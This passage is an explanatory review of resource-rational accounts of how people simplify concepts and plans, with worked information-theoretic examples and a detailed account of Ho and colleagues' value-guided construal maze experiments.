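# Resource-rational accounts of how people simplify concepts and tasks

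## What resource-rational accounts claim about concepts

Resource-rational analysis is an approach in cognitive science that explains a mental process as the best use of limited time, memory and computation for a given problem. Researchers apply it to the rules of thumb people use to make decisions and to their representations, meaning whatever a mind or machine uses internally to stand for part of the world. A concept such as "dog" or "shortcut" is a representation. It is also an abstraction, because it drops details so that different situations can be treated as the same. Resource-rational accounts hold that people drop details when keeping them would take more time, memory or computation than they are worth.

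Leaving details out of a map can make it more useful. A town's cycling map marks gradients and cycle paths but not car parks, while its driving map marks car parks but not gradients. A cyclist who stopped at a junction to consult a complete map, with every kerb and drain marked, might spend longer reading than riding. Whether an omission is useful depends on the town and the journey, but also on how quickly the traveller reads maps.

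### From bounded rationality to resource-rational analysis

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which action ranks highest. Simon wanted a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing power that organisms have. This idea is called bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality. In Simon's version, the organism may deliberately simplify its model of a situation until it can compute with it.

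Simon's example was chess. In the middle game, eight moves by each side allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon considered a player who looks only for a clearly won position and sorts positions into won, drawn and lost instead of grading them finely. In two positions that Simon tried, this player needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The player settles for a good move instead of searching for the best one. Simon also counted the organism's own limits among the fixed conditions of its problem, so part of "the environment" is inside the organism.

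The psychologist John Anderson developed a method called rational analysis, which derives predictions about thinking from the statistics of the environment rather than from an assumed structure of the mind (Anderson, 1991, *Is human cognition adaptive?*). The theorist specifies the goal of a mental system, models the environment to which it has adapted, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, and derives the optimal behaviour. The theorist then compares the predictions with existing experiments and repeats the process if they are off.

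Memory was one of Anderson's most developed cases. The goal is to have an item ready when a person needs it, and the chance of needing it depends on how often and how recently it has come up in the environment. According to the entry on rational analysis in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, the model's only computational assumption is that memories become available one after another. Forgetting then makes sense because people seldom need what they haven't used for a long time, and this explanation doesn't require any claim about decay in the brain.

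Critics call rational analyses "just-so stories" because a theorist can invent an environment to suit the data. Theorists can address this objection by measuring the environment. Anderson and Lael Schooler did this for memory by tracking how words recur in *New York Times* headlines, treating each appearance as a demand on the reader's memory. The pattern resembled the one assumed in the memory model. Many other rational analyses lack this kind of evidence.

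In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) account for people's cognitive limits. They use a standard from artificial intelligence called bounded optimality, under which a program is optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Their method for applying this standard to people has five steps.

1. Describe what a mental ability is for, as a problem with an ideal solution.
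2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind could run, with the cost of each and the benefit of greater accuracy.
3. Find the procedure in that class with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with human data.
5. Where the two disagree, revise the account of the problem or of the mind's limits and go round again, stopping once the assumptions are realistic enough.

Anderson's method has no real counterpart to the second step. Lieder and Griffiths state the balance in the third step for heuristics, the rules of thumb with which people make single decisions, and then extend the principle to representations. For a representation it takes this general form:

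r* = the r in R that maximises E[U | r] − C(r)

R is the set of representations that a mind could use. E[U | r] is the expected utility of a representation r, the average value of the outcomes when a person acts on it, and C(r) is the cost of building, holding and using it. Both terms have to be in the same unit, so Lieder and Griffiths treat cost as lost opportunity, since time and memory used for one decision are unavailable for the next. Value-guided construal, a model of how people choose which details to plan with, is one instance of this approach.

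An example with invented figures illustrates the formula. A cyclist wants to get home soon and can choose among three maps. A map showing only streets takes 1 minute to read, and the ride takes 30. A map that also shows gradients takes 3 minutes to read, but the cyclist can use it to avoid the hills, which cuts the ride to 22. A map showing everything takes 9 minutes to read and includes one more alley, which cuts the ride to 21. The totals are 31, 25 and 30 minutes, so the second map is the resource-rational choice, even though the third gives the fastest ride.

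Simon had already argued in 1955 that an organism generally does not know how many resources its own search and thinking use, so it cannot weigh them against the benefit. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to do this calculation in their heads, because evolution, childhood development and learning have done most of the searching and people just use the result. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Adaptation shapes a mechanism only as far as performance depends on it, so there is little reason to expect the optimum where many mechanisms do about equally well or where mistaken beliefs have few consequences. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and present the approach as a method for turning assumptions into testable models. They consider it still unknown how resource-rational people really are.

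A second objection concerns the cost term. In a commentary printed with the article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that theorists can treat anything as a constraint. The constraint is time in one model, the number of variables in another and the effort of speaking in a third, and a theorist with that much freedom can fit almost any data. They would use a single limit in every model, on the amount of information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths want researchers to measure limits independently or, failing that, to judge a model on phenomena it was not built to explain. They admit that researchers often estimate the limits from behaviour instead. When researchers adjust a limit until the model matches the data, the match is weak evidence that people have that limit.

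### Tools for stating tasks and costs

Comparing representations requires a description of the task that does not depend on any of them. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the rewards. For the ride home, the states are junctions and the actions are turns. A left turn at the river leads to the market with probability 0.9 and to a closed bridge with probability 0.1, and each minute on the road gives a reward of −1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In a partially observable version, the traveller sees only clues to the state, such as a street sign in fog.

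A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Identifying one of eight equally likely streets takes three bits, because three such questions narrow eight possibilities to one. When some possibilities are more likely than others, the average amount of information is smaller. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures this average by weighting the information from each possibility, −log₂ p(x), by its probability. A bridge that is open nine days in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits a day.

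Mutual information is how many bits one variable tells you about another. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write it as an entropy minus a conditional entropy, or in the usual notation:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about X before learning Y, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a friend is waiting at one of four equally likely junctions, which is two bits of uncertainty. A message giving the correct half of town leaves two possible junctions, or one bit of uncertainty, so the message and the location share one bit of information. Sweeney and colleagues, among others, count in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Bates, Sims and Jacobs measure the capacity of visual memory as the mutual information between what a person stores and what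 the person later retrieves. Someone with high capacity can recall the fine detail of a picture, while someone with low capacity can recall only that it showed a boy eating an apple.

Description length is the length of the shortest description of something in a given language. "AB five hundred times" describes a string of a thousand letters, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Description length depends on the language used, since a one-storey house is "bungalow" in English but needs a longer phrase in a language without such a word. Mutual information and description length both measure how much a simplification saves, but mutual information depends on probabilities across many cases, while description length applies to a single object or rule.

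### Two explanations of a concept

Resource-rational accounts explain a concept such as "bird" by the limits of the people who use it. On this view, people have too little memory and plan too slowly to treat every animal as a separate case, and "bird" is about as fine a grouping as they can manage. The rival explanation is that the concept reflects a cluster that exists in the world. Animals with feathers mostly have wings and beaks as well, so any careful observer would end up grouping them.

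In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that category systems serve cognitive economy, providing "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". She also proposed that the perceived world has structure, so that wings, for example, go with feathers more often than with fur. In her account, categories achieve cognitive economy by following this structure as closely as possible.

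A human concept that matches a real cluster could be explained by the structure of the world or by the need to save mental resources, because a good compression exploits real regularities. If feathers and wings occurred together no more often than expected by chance, the mutual information between them would be zero, and a concept that bundled them would save nothing. A mind that sought only to save resources would therefore still form concepts that match real clusters. Real clusters also exist at many levels (animals, birds, sparrows, house sparrows), and their existence does not settle which level a person should use.

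Missing detail in a concept is evidence of limited capacity only if the detail would have helped. Rosch points out that an organism gains by ignoring differences that are irrelevant to its purposes, and this would be true even if it had a vast memory.

Rosch wrote of the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it. Dogs, for example, perceive a structure of smells that people cannot detect. Existing categories may also affect what people perceive: they may pick out "wings" as a separate part of an animal partly because they already have the category "bird". The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* entry on categorization treats as an open question whether concepts reflect a structure that existed before them or help to impose one.

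In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of a 1969 book, Simon gives the example of an ant whose path across a beach is winding and hard to describe. The path is complex because the beach is; the ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon suggested that human thinking is also a simple system whose behaviour looks complicated because its surroundings are. But he qualified this by counting the contents of a person's memory as part of the surroundings. That makes nearly everything a person has learned part of the environment, so the mind is simple more or less by definition.

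Working out how much capacity and the world each shape concepts requires first defining the two. Here capacity means how much information a mind can hold and how fast it can process it, and the world means the regularities in what the mind encounters. Goals, which determine what is worth knowing, vary along with the world.

### Varying capacity and varying the world

In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, with J. C. Shaw, set a requirement for theories that leads to a test. As Simon and Newell restate it in *Human Problem Solving*, a theory should show how behaviour changes with changes "inside" the problem solver and with changes in the task. For concepts, this means two comparisons. In one, the experimenter holds the world fixed and varies capacity, for instance by occupying part of people's memory with a second task, cutting the time allowed, or comparing people with different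 memory spans. In the other, the experimenter holds capacity fixed and changes which features occur together or which mistakes are serious. The cyclist's maps illustrate both comparisons, measured in total minutes from opening the map to reaching home.

| Map | Original case | Reader ten times as fast | Same reader, flat town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets only | 31 | 30.1 | **23** |
| Streets and gradients | **25** | 22.3 | 25 |
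| Everything | 30 | **21.9** | 30 |

A much faster reader in the same town does best with the map of everything, so the original preference for the middle map was partly due to slow reading. For the original reader in a flat town, the gradients are useless (the ride takes 22 minutes with or without them), so the preference was also partly due to the hills. A concept is a product of limits if it changes only when capacity changes. If it stays the same through large changes in capacity but shifts whenever the regularities or the goal do, its form comes mainly from the world.

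Real results will seldom be so clear. A reader twice as fast should still choose the middle map, and with these figures the fullest map becomes the best choice only when reading is more than six times as fast. If a modest change in capacity leaves a concept unchanged, the change may have been too small to make another concept the better choice. Simon and Newell similarly warn that an adaptive system's behaviour mostly reflects its task, and that its limits show only when the task strains them. An easy experiment can therefore make capacity look irrelevant.

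The two factors can also change together. Time pressure leaves people less time both to think and to learn the regularities. Raising the stakes changes the goal, but in some of the models that Lieder and Griffiths review, people also commit more memory or attention when more depends on the answer, so the capacity they use changes too. A concept that persists after the world has changed may reflect a limit, or the learner may just not have caught up yet.

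Human capacities vary within a fairly narrow range, but machines can have capacities outside it. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to limited time, computation and communication, and AI systems need not face these limits in the same way. The natural abstraction hypothesis says that many different minds will converge on the same low-dimensional summaries of the world. On this hypothesis, AI systems would share some human concepts even if their capacities were very different from ours.

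## Trading accuracy against the cost of information

Bits can serve as a common measure of the cost of information in many kinds of task, because they measure how much detail a representation keeps, whatever the subject. Rate-distortion theory, founded by the mathematician Claude Shannon, describes mathematically the least error possible with a given number of bits.

Take a thermometer that shows only the words "cold", "mild" and "hot". Call the true temperature X and the word on display Z. The distortion d(x, z) is the size of the error when the temperature is x and the display shows z, for instance the number of degrees by which a reader's guess is off. With more words readers could guess better, but the display would carry more bits. The best display minimises

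I(X; Z) + λ E[d(X, Z)]

The first term is the mutual information between temperature and word. The second is the average distortion multiplied by λ, the number of bits worth using to remove one unit of error. At λ = 0, errors don't matter, so the display can show the same word all year. As λ rises, finer distinctions become worth the extra bits they require. The same mathematics can divide a fixed number of bits among several signals, such as those of different sensory neurons.

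A theorist has to choose the distortion first, and Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, pointed out that this choice already settles which features of the signal count. A written transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave. It loses nothing for someone who wants only the words, but it is little help in recognising the speaker. In place of a distortion, their method uses a second variable, Y, which the code should help to predict. The best code minimises

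I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The code keeps the words if Y is the words, and the voice if Y is the speaker's identity. At β = 0 every sound gets the same code, and as β grows the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. In the solution, two sounds tend to share a code when they lead to the same expectations about Y, even if they sound very different. Researchers no longer have to choose a distortion, but they still have to choose Y. The method has since been used to study colour naming.

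### The price of fitting actions to situations

When a representation is meant to guide action, the natural measure of error is lost reward. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking each action a in each state s. Policy complexity is I(S; A), the mutual information between the states and the actions chosen in them. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) give the example of a doctor who prescribes the same treatment to everybody, and so has a policy complexity of zero. Tailoring treatments to each patient's profile would make it high, and the doctor would have to take in and remember much more.

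If Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and each unit of information costs 1/β, the best policy maximises E[Q(s,a)] − (1/β) I(S; A). It has the form

π(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp(β Q(s,a))

where p(a) is how often the policy chooses a across all states. The exponential comes from the way mutual information charges for an action. Choosing a in state s costs (1/β) log[π(a|s)/p(a)], which is large when the action is common in that state and rare elsewhere. At the optimum, reward minus this charge is the same for every action in use in a given state, because otherwise the decision-maker could gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. Solving that equality for π(a|s) gives the formula. Since p(a) itself depends on the policy, a computer finds the answer by guessing p(a), working out the policy, recalculating p(a) and repeating until nothing changes.

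The factor p(a) works like a habit. When the use of information is heavily penalized (β is small), the decision-maker mostly repeats whatever action does well in general. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found this bias in people, who favoured actions that were frequent across the whole task, and more so when several states shared a good action or when there was more to remember. Models without compression could not reproduce the pattern.

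### An example with four states

Suppose there are four equally likely states, each with its own best action worth 1. States 1 and 2 are partners, and so are states 3 and 4. In each state, the partner's best action is worth 0.8, and any other action is worth 0.

A decision-maker with a separate action for each state earns 1.0. One who uses a single action for both states in each pair earns 1 half the time and 0.8 the other half, or 0.9 on average. One who always takes the same action earns (1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45. The number of bits each strategy needs follows from a bound in *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016), which limits the information a code carries to the logarithm of its number of words. Four equally common actions therefore need 2 bits, two need 1 bit and one needs none. The table gives the reward left after subtracting a penalty per bit, for three sizes of penalty.

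| Policy | Reward | Bits | Left at 0.05 a bit | Left at 0.2 a bit | Left at 0.5 a bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate actions | 1.0 | 2 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Two groups | 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| One action | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |

Moving from one action to two groups gains 0.45 for one bit, and moving from there to four separate actions gains 0.1 for one more bit. Among deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, two groups are therefore best when the penalty per bit is between 0.1 and 0.45.

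The payoffs determine where the category boundary falls. Grouping state 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 also requires one bit but earns only 0.5, so it is never the better grouping, whatever the price of information. The number of categories depends on that price, but if the partner's action were worth 1 instead of 0.8, two groups would earn as much as four and would be better at any price above zero.

A policy that mixes actions at random can do better than any of the three in the table. When information costs 0.2 per bit, the formula gives a policy that takes the state's own best action 64% of the time, the partner's 32% and each of the others 2%. Its average reward is 0.896 and it uses 0.84 bits, which leaves 0.73 after subtracting the cost of information. Of those 0.84 bits, 0.76 identify which pair the state belongs to. The policy still groups the states into pairs, but it doesn't treat the two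 members of a pair exactly alike. As the cost per bit rises, it shifts gradually from fine distinctions to coarse ones, so only the deterministic policies have sharp thresholds at 0.1 and 0.45.

### Abstraction in limited decision-makers

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) used this trade-off in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* to argue that abstraction may result from limited information processing. In one simulation, a shop sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. The ideal recommendation for someone who has bought a laptop is a laptop sleeve, worth 3 units, but a sleeve is worth nothing to a customer who has bought anything else. The best-selling item in the "computers" category is worth 2.2 units to anyone who has bought a laptop, a monitor or a game pad, and the best seller in all of electronics is worth 1.6 to an even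 wider group.

As information becomes easier to process, the shop's best policy moves from very general recommendations to category best sellers and then to specific items. The changes are abrupt here because each level has its own set of actions, which comes into use all at once. The program treats laptops and monitors alike because one recommendation does fairly well for both, even though it was given no measure of how similar the products are. But the researchers wrote the categories into the payoffs, so the simulation explains how a limited decision-maker picks a level but not where the levels come from.

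A second simulation separates perception from action. An animal meets others of nine sizes: three sizes of insect, three of rodent and three of large cat. It can ambush, sneak up, flee or use more specialised hunting methods for particular prey. With plenty of capacity, the animal does best by using about two bits of perceptual information to tell the insects apart and to tell rodents from cats. It doesn't distinguish one cat from another, since the right response to every cat is to flee. When Genewein and colleagues increased the penalty on information tenfold at the stage where the animal chooses its action, it no longer had a use for the concept of a medium-sized animal. It stopped distinguishing insects from rodents and perceived only predator and prey.

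The world and the payoffs were the same in both versions, so by the test of varying capacity alone, "medium-sized animal" results from how much the animal can process. The cats stay grouped together however small the penalty on information becomes, as long as it is above zero, so that grouping comes from the payoffs.

In *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019) ran a similar test on eleven people, including the lead author. Participants watched moving dots, some of which traced an ellipse, and then reported how round the ellipse was. A correct answer earned 1 point if they chose from twelve narrow intervals, 0.8 if they chose from six wider ones, and 0.6 if they chose from three very wide ones. A wrong answer earned nothing. The researchers made the ellipse harder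 to see by adding stray dots, and cut the time for answering from 5 seconds to 450 milliseconds.

People chose wider intervals as the conditions became harder. A simple computer program identified every ellipse correctly even in the hardest condition, so the difficulty came from the viewers' own limits, not from missing information in the display. Participants adapted to those limits, but achieved only about 70% of the gain over an uninformed choice that an ideal decision-maker with the same number of bits could have achieved. Because the experimenters fixed the intervals people could choose from, the result concerns how many categories people use, not where they would draw the boundaries.

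### How mental cost grows

Liu and colleagues asked how demanding a bit of policy complexity is for a person, and whether the second bit is as demanding as the first. In their experiments, people saw an image and pressed a key, and each image had one key that usually gave the highest reward. After training, the researchers changed the conditions and estimated policy complexity from the keys people pressed.

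Complexity takes time as well as effort, because people respond more slowly when they take more account of the image. If the next image appears at once, a slow response uses time the person could have spent earning more. A long pause between images makes slowness matter less. In the first experiment (97 people in the analysis), complexity rose as the pause increased from 0 to 2 seconds. In the second and third (99 and 153 people), it rose with the number of images to remember, up to seven. In the fourth (119 people), every trial was the same length, so answering fast earned nothing extra, and complexity rose as the larger reward for a correct key increased from 0.025 to 2.5 cents.

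In all four experiments, people earned close to the most possible at the complexity they used. But they used less complexity than would have been best if time were the only cost. Liu and colleagues inferred that complexity also has a mental cost, and compared models with no mental cost, a cost proportional to the number of bits, and a quadratic cost, in which each additional bit costs more than the last. They scored each model by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting.

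Adding a cost proportional to complexity improved the score by at least 244 points in every experiment. Making the cost quadratic improved the score by a further 28, 37, 34 and 127 points. The evidence that people act as if complexity has a cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how that cost grows, and Liu and colleagues tested only these two forms.

A cost that grows faster than the number of bits favours concepts with an intermediate level of detail. If the cost in the four-state example is k times the square of the number of bits, a separate action for each state costs four times as much as two groups, instead of twice as much. Two groups are then the best deterministic policy for any k from 0.04 to 0.45, a wider range than before. For k just below 0.04, the best policy keeps one pair as a group and splits the other. Under a proportional cost, that policy is never better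 than both two groups and four separate actions.

It also makes a capacity limit hard to detect. If each bit takes more effort than the one before, people will stop adding detail before they reach that limit. Liu and colleagues did not find a limit, since complexity was still rising between six and seven images.

### Simple representations in undemanding tasks

Psychologists disagree about how much visual information people keep when they make a decision about what they see. In a 2020 experiment by Yeon and Rahnev, people glimpsed an array of circles in four colours and picked the most common colour. Their answers fitted a model in which people keep only the colour that seemed most common and forget how the others compared. One explanation is that the brain's decision stage has little capacity. Another is that people had no need to remember the other colours, because the most common one was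 always among the options.

*Beyond Suboptimality* (Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu, 2025) made the task progressively harder to do with a simple representation. It compared a model that keeps one colour with models that keep the top two or all four. It used trials with all four options, on which the three models make the same prediction, to find out how well each person saw the colours. It then tested the models on trials with two options, where their predictions differ. Each of the three experiments had 30 participants, who saw each array of 49 circles for half a second.

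The first experiment used 16 circles of one colour and 11 of each of the others. In one phase the researchers added trials that left out the most common colour. The one-colour model fitted best, but its lead was at most 2.2 points on a standard scale of fit, where 3 is a common threshold, which was too small to favour any model. In the second experiment the counts were 20, 17, 9 and 3. Knowing the two most common colours was enough for every trial except those that paired the two rarest, and the two-colour model fitted best. On trials from the original design, it fitted better than the one-colour model by 8 points and the four-colour model by 5.

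In the third experiment, Lee and colleagues changed the counts to 23, 19, 6 and 1 and made half of all trials a choice between the two rarest colours. Someone who kept information about only the two most common colours would have had to guess on those trials. The four-colour model now fitted 28 points better than the two-colour model and 73 points better than the one-colour model.

So people can hold all four colours in mind when they need to, and a simple representation in an easy task is poor evidence that they can't form a richer one. The comparison is imperfect because different people took part in each experiment and the counts changed along with the demands. Colours are easier to rank when their counts are as uneven as 6 and 1, so the third experiment doesn't show that viewers in the first could have ranked theirs. Participants also knew the four possible colours in advance, which is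 rare outside a laboratory.

These results are evidence against a low fixed limit on what people can represent, but they fit well with a cost for representing information. If keeping all four colours had no cost, viewers would have had no reason to keep fewer in the easier tasks.

### The objection that costs are too flexible

Even when bits are the only measure of cost, a theorist can choose the cost per bit to fit the data. In the four-state table, two groups are optimal at a cost of 0.2 per bit, and a single action is optimal at 0.5. Without independent evidence of the cost per bit, calling either choice optimal adds nothing to a description of it.

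Some behaviour, such as grouping state 1 with state 3, is not optimal at any cost of information. But a theorist can still make the model fit by supposing that the person values the outcomes differently from the experimenter. Liu and colleagues made such an adjustment in their fourth experiment. In the low-reward condition, less than one cent was at stake in total, so their model predicted that people would ignore the images. People didn't, so the researchers assumed that a correct answer felt worth 75% as much as in the high-reward condition. People may well enjoy being right, but the researchers chose the figure to fit the data, and the quadratic cost had its largest lead in this experiment.

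In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) accepts much of the objection. If anything that impairs performance counts as a constraint, then everyone does as well as their constraints allow, and no observation could refute the claim that people are resource-rational. Researchers can still be wrong about which constraints people have. Fleig-Goldstein advises them to start with few and add more only when needed to explain the data, because a model with fewer constraints rules out more behaviour and is easier to refute. This defends the method but gives up the claim that resource-rationality is a discovery about people. It also does not rank two models with different constraints, such as one with limited memory and one with limited energy.

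One way researchers can reduce this freedom is to measure limits and costs independently, as Lieder and Griffiths recommend. Lee and colleagues did this by using one kind of trial to estimate what people saw and another to test the models. Liu and colleagues estimated the time cost from response times, but they inferred the mental cost from the same choices it was meant to explain.

Another is to register predictions before collecting the data. Liu and colleagues did this for the effects of pauses, set sizes and rewards, but they fitted their cost curves afterwards, so the curves deserve less confidence than the effects. Even a registered prediction is weak support if other theories make it too, and almost every theory is consistent with people trying harder for 2.5 cents than for a fortieth of a cent. Comparisons with rival models therefore matter, such as the one in which Lai and Gershman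 found that models without compression failed.

A fixed cost per bit can be tested by checking whether it explains several of a person's choices. Suppose a person in the four-state task uses two groups when the partner's action earns a reward of 0.8, and four separate actions when it earns 0.5. If the cost is proportional to the number of bits and the person's policies are deterministic, the cost per bit must lie between 0.1 and 0.25. When the partner's action earns 0.4, separate actions are best at any cost per bit below 0.3, so the person should keep using them, and a return to two groups would refute the fixed cost.

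## Choosing which details to include in a plan

Someone planning a route has to decide which parts of the map to think about, even when the whole map is in view. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) treats this decision as a problem with a best answer. Ho and colleagues propose that people plan with a construal, a temporary model of the task that leaves out some details. A person dragging a coffee table across a living room might think about how the table moves and forget the couch behind them. This simplification is in addition to the kind described by most theories of planning since Newell and Simon, which assume that people hold a complete description of the task and save effort while searching it, for instance by looking only a few chess moves ahead. Ho and colleagues' model, value-guided construal, calculates which details an ideal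 planner with limited resources would keep.

### How the model scores a construal

The model starts from a Markov decision process and splits its transition probabilities into pieces, each covering one cause and its effect. In a maze, one piece covers ordinary movement: pressing an arrow key moves a marker one square. Each obstacle has its own piece, which stops the marker from entering certain squares. A construal c is a subset of these pieces, and multiplying them gives the transition probabilities of the maze as the planner imagines it:

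P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), over the pieces φᵢ in c

Here s is the current square, a is the key pressed and s′ is the next square. The sign ∝ means the products still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Because the pieces multiply, any one of them can rule out an outcome. Ho and colleagues gave the movement piece a probability of 0.99999 for moving and 0.00001 for staying put. An obstacle's piece gives entering the obstacle a probability of zero. When the planner tries to move into an obstacle, multiplying the two pieces leaves staying put as the only possible outcome, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. If the construal omits the obstacle, the planner imagines walking through it. A simpler construal keeps the same squares, keys and goal, and changes only what the planner expects the keys to do.

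The planner then finds the best plan for the imagined maze, π_c. The plan's utility, U(π_c), is what it earns in the real maze, with every obstacle present. A short cut through a forgotten wall looks excellent in the imagined maze and fails in the real one. The value of representation is this utility minus a cost for each piece in the construal:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

|c| is the number of pieces in a construal. Every construal of a maze includes movement and some fixed central walls, so construals differ in size only by the number of obstacles they include. Each step towards the goal and each obstacle in the construal adds a penalty of 1.

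People might not always pick the best construal, so the model makes better ones more probable:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / 0.1)

This is a softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature this low, a construal that scores one point less than another is about 22,000 times less likely. The model predicts how aware people will be of an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

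Seven obstacles can form 128 construals, and the researchers' program solved the maze under each one. The researchers do not claim that people do this, which would take far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. Ho explains in TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?* that the experiments test whether people simplify well, but not how they do it.

### A worked maze

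In an invented maze on an 11-by-11 grid, the goal is eight squares to the right of the start, in the same row. Obstacle A, a vertical wall four squares long, stands between them. Going round its lower end takes 12 steps and going round its upper end takes 14. Obstacle B is in the top right-hand corner, away from these routes.

The program gives the first step a penalty of 1 and multiplies the penalty by 0.99 for each later step, which keeps the total finite even if the marker never arrives. A marker that pushes against a wall forever gets a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which equals 100. A 12-step route gets (1 − 0.99¹²)/0.01, or about 11.4.

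| Obstacles in the construal | Planned route | Utility in the real maze | Cost | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 steps, straight ahead | −100 (stuck at A) | 0 | −100 |
| B | 8 steps, straight ahead | −100 (stuck at A) | 1 | −101 |
| A | 12 steps, round the lower end | −11.4 | 1 | **−12.4** |
| A and B | 12 steps, round the lower end | −11.4 | 2 | −13.4 |

Including A adds a penalty of 1 and saves almost 89. Including B as well adds another penalty of 1 and does not change the route. The softmax rule therefore gives A a probability of nearly 1 and B a probability of about 0.00005.

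If a third obstacle, C, closes the gap below A, the best real route is the 14-step one round the top, which never comes near C. But a planner who thinks only of A will still head for the lower end and get stuck at C, for a score of −101. A construal with both A and C leads to the upper route and scores −13.1 − 2, or −15.1. C is worth including even though it is far from the best route, because it blocks the lower one.

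### What people remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles, each made of four squares. Participants used the arrow keys to move a circle to the goal and earned 10 cents if they did so without pausing too long. Afterwards, the researchers highlighted each obstacle in turn and asked, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" People answered on an eight-point scale, which the researchers rescaled from 0 to 1.

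An obstacle's average rating rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability that people would include it in their plan. But people could see the obstacles as they moved, so they might have noticed some on the way without having planned around them. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles became invisible at the first step but still blocked the way, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. On half the trials, the researchers stopped them after two steps and immediately asked for the ratings. The ratings followed the model almost as closely as in the first experiment.

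In most mazes the relevant obstacles are also close to the route, so people who remembered whatever was near their path would give similar answers. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four "critical mazes", with obstacles like C that affect the choice of route but are far from it. They also replaced self-reports with a memory test for 78 of the participants. After each maze, these people saw one green and one yellow obstacle, had to say which one had been in the maze, and rated their confidence. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence, as well as the awareness ratings of a separate group who solved the same mazes.

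People's ratings of their own awareness are a weak measure on their own, but here they agree with the other measures. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the data and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the awareness ratings for obstacles and how accurately a different group remembered them.

### Looking and moving without planning

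Some obstacles might be memorable because of where they are on the screen, or because a person has just steered past them. Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments to test these possibilities. In the perceptual control for the memory test, 88 new participants saw the same patterns but had to press a key if a red dot appeared. Each saw a pattern for as long as an original participant had studied it before moving, then answered the same questions. In the execution control, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's exact path, so they made the same moves without having to plan them.

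The researchers then predicted the planners' answers from the average answers in both controls, and tested whether adding the construal model improved the prediction. It did for all three measures, but accounting for the controls shrank the model's coefficients. The coefficient for memory accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, whereas the one for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039 and the one for awareness from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of the pattern in awareness and confidence therefore seems to come from looking and moving, so the accuracy result is better evidence that planning itself affects what people keep in mind.

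Memory tests come after planning, so Ho and colleagues also tracked planning as it happened. They hid the obstacles and let people uncover them one at a time by moving the mouse over them. In samples of 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the critical mazes, participants were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model predicted they would include in their plans, and looked at them for longer.

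This result is harder to interpret than it looks, because people can't know whether a hidden obstacle matters until they uncover it. They may have imagined a route and checked the squares along it. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) report in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that a model of this kind fits the mouse data better than value-guided construal does.

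### Comparison with ten other predictors

People might also notice certain obstacles as a by-product of planning with the complete maze. A planner who imagines promising moves first will repeatedly encounter some obstacles in imagination and never reach others. Ho and colleagues took two predictors from computer programs that search this way. Two more came from theories of how people learn the layout of a task. One was how much an obstacle overlaps the squares a person would expect to cross if the maze were empty, and the other was its distance from a bottleneck, a narrow passage between two regions. The last six were simpler: the obstacle's distance from the start, the goal, the central walls, the centre of the grid and the path taken, and when the person came closest to it.

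For this comparison the researchers used a version of their model in which the planner can change construals during the journey. If V(s, c) is the value of being at square s with construal c in mind, then

V(s, c) = U(s) + max over c′ of [Σ P(s′ | s, c′) V(s′, c′) − |c′ − c|]

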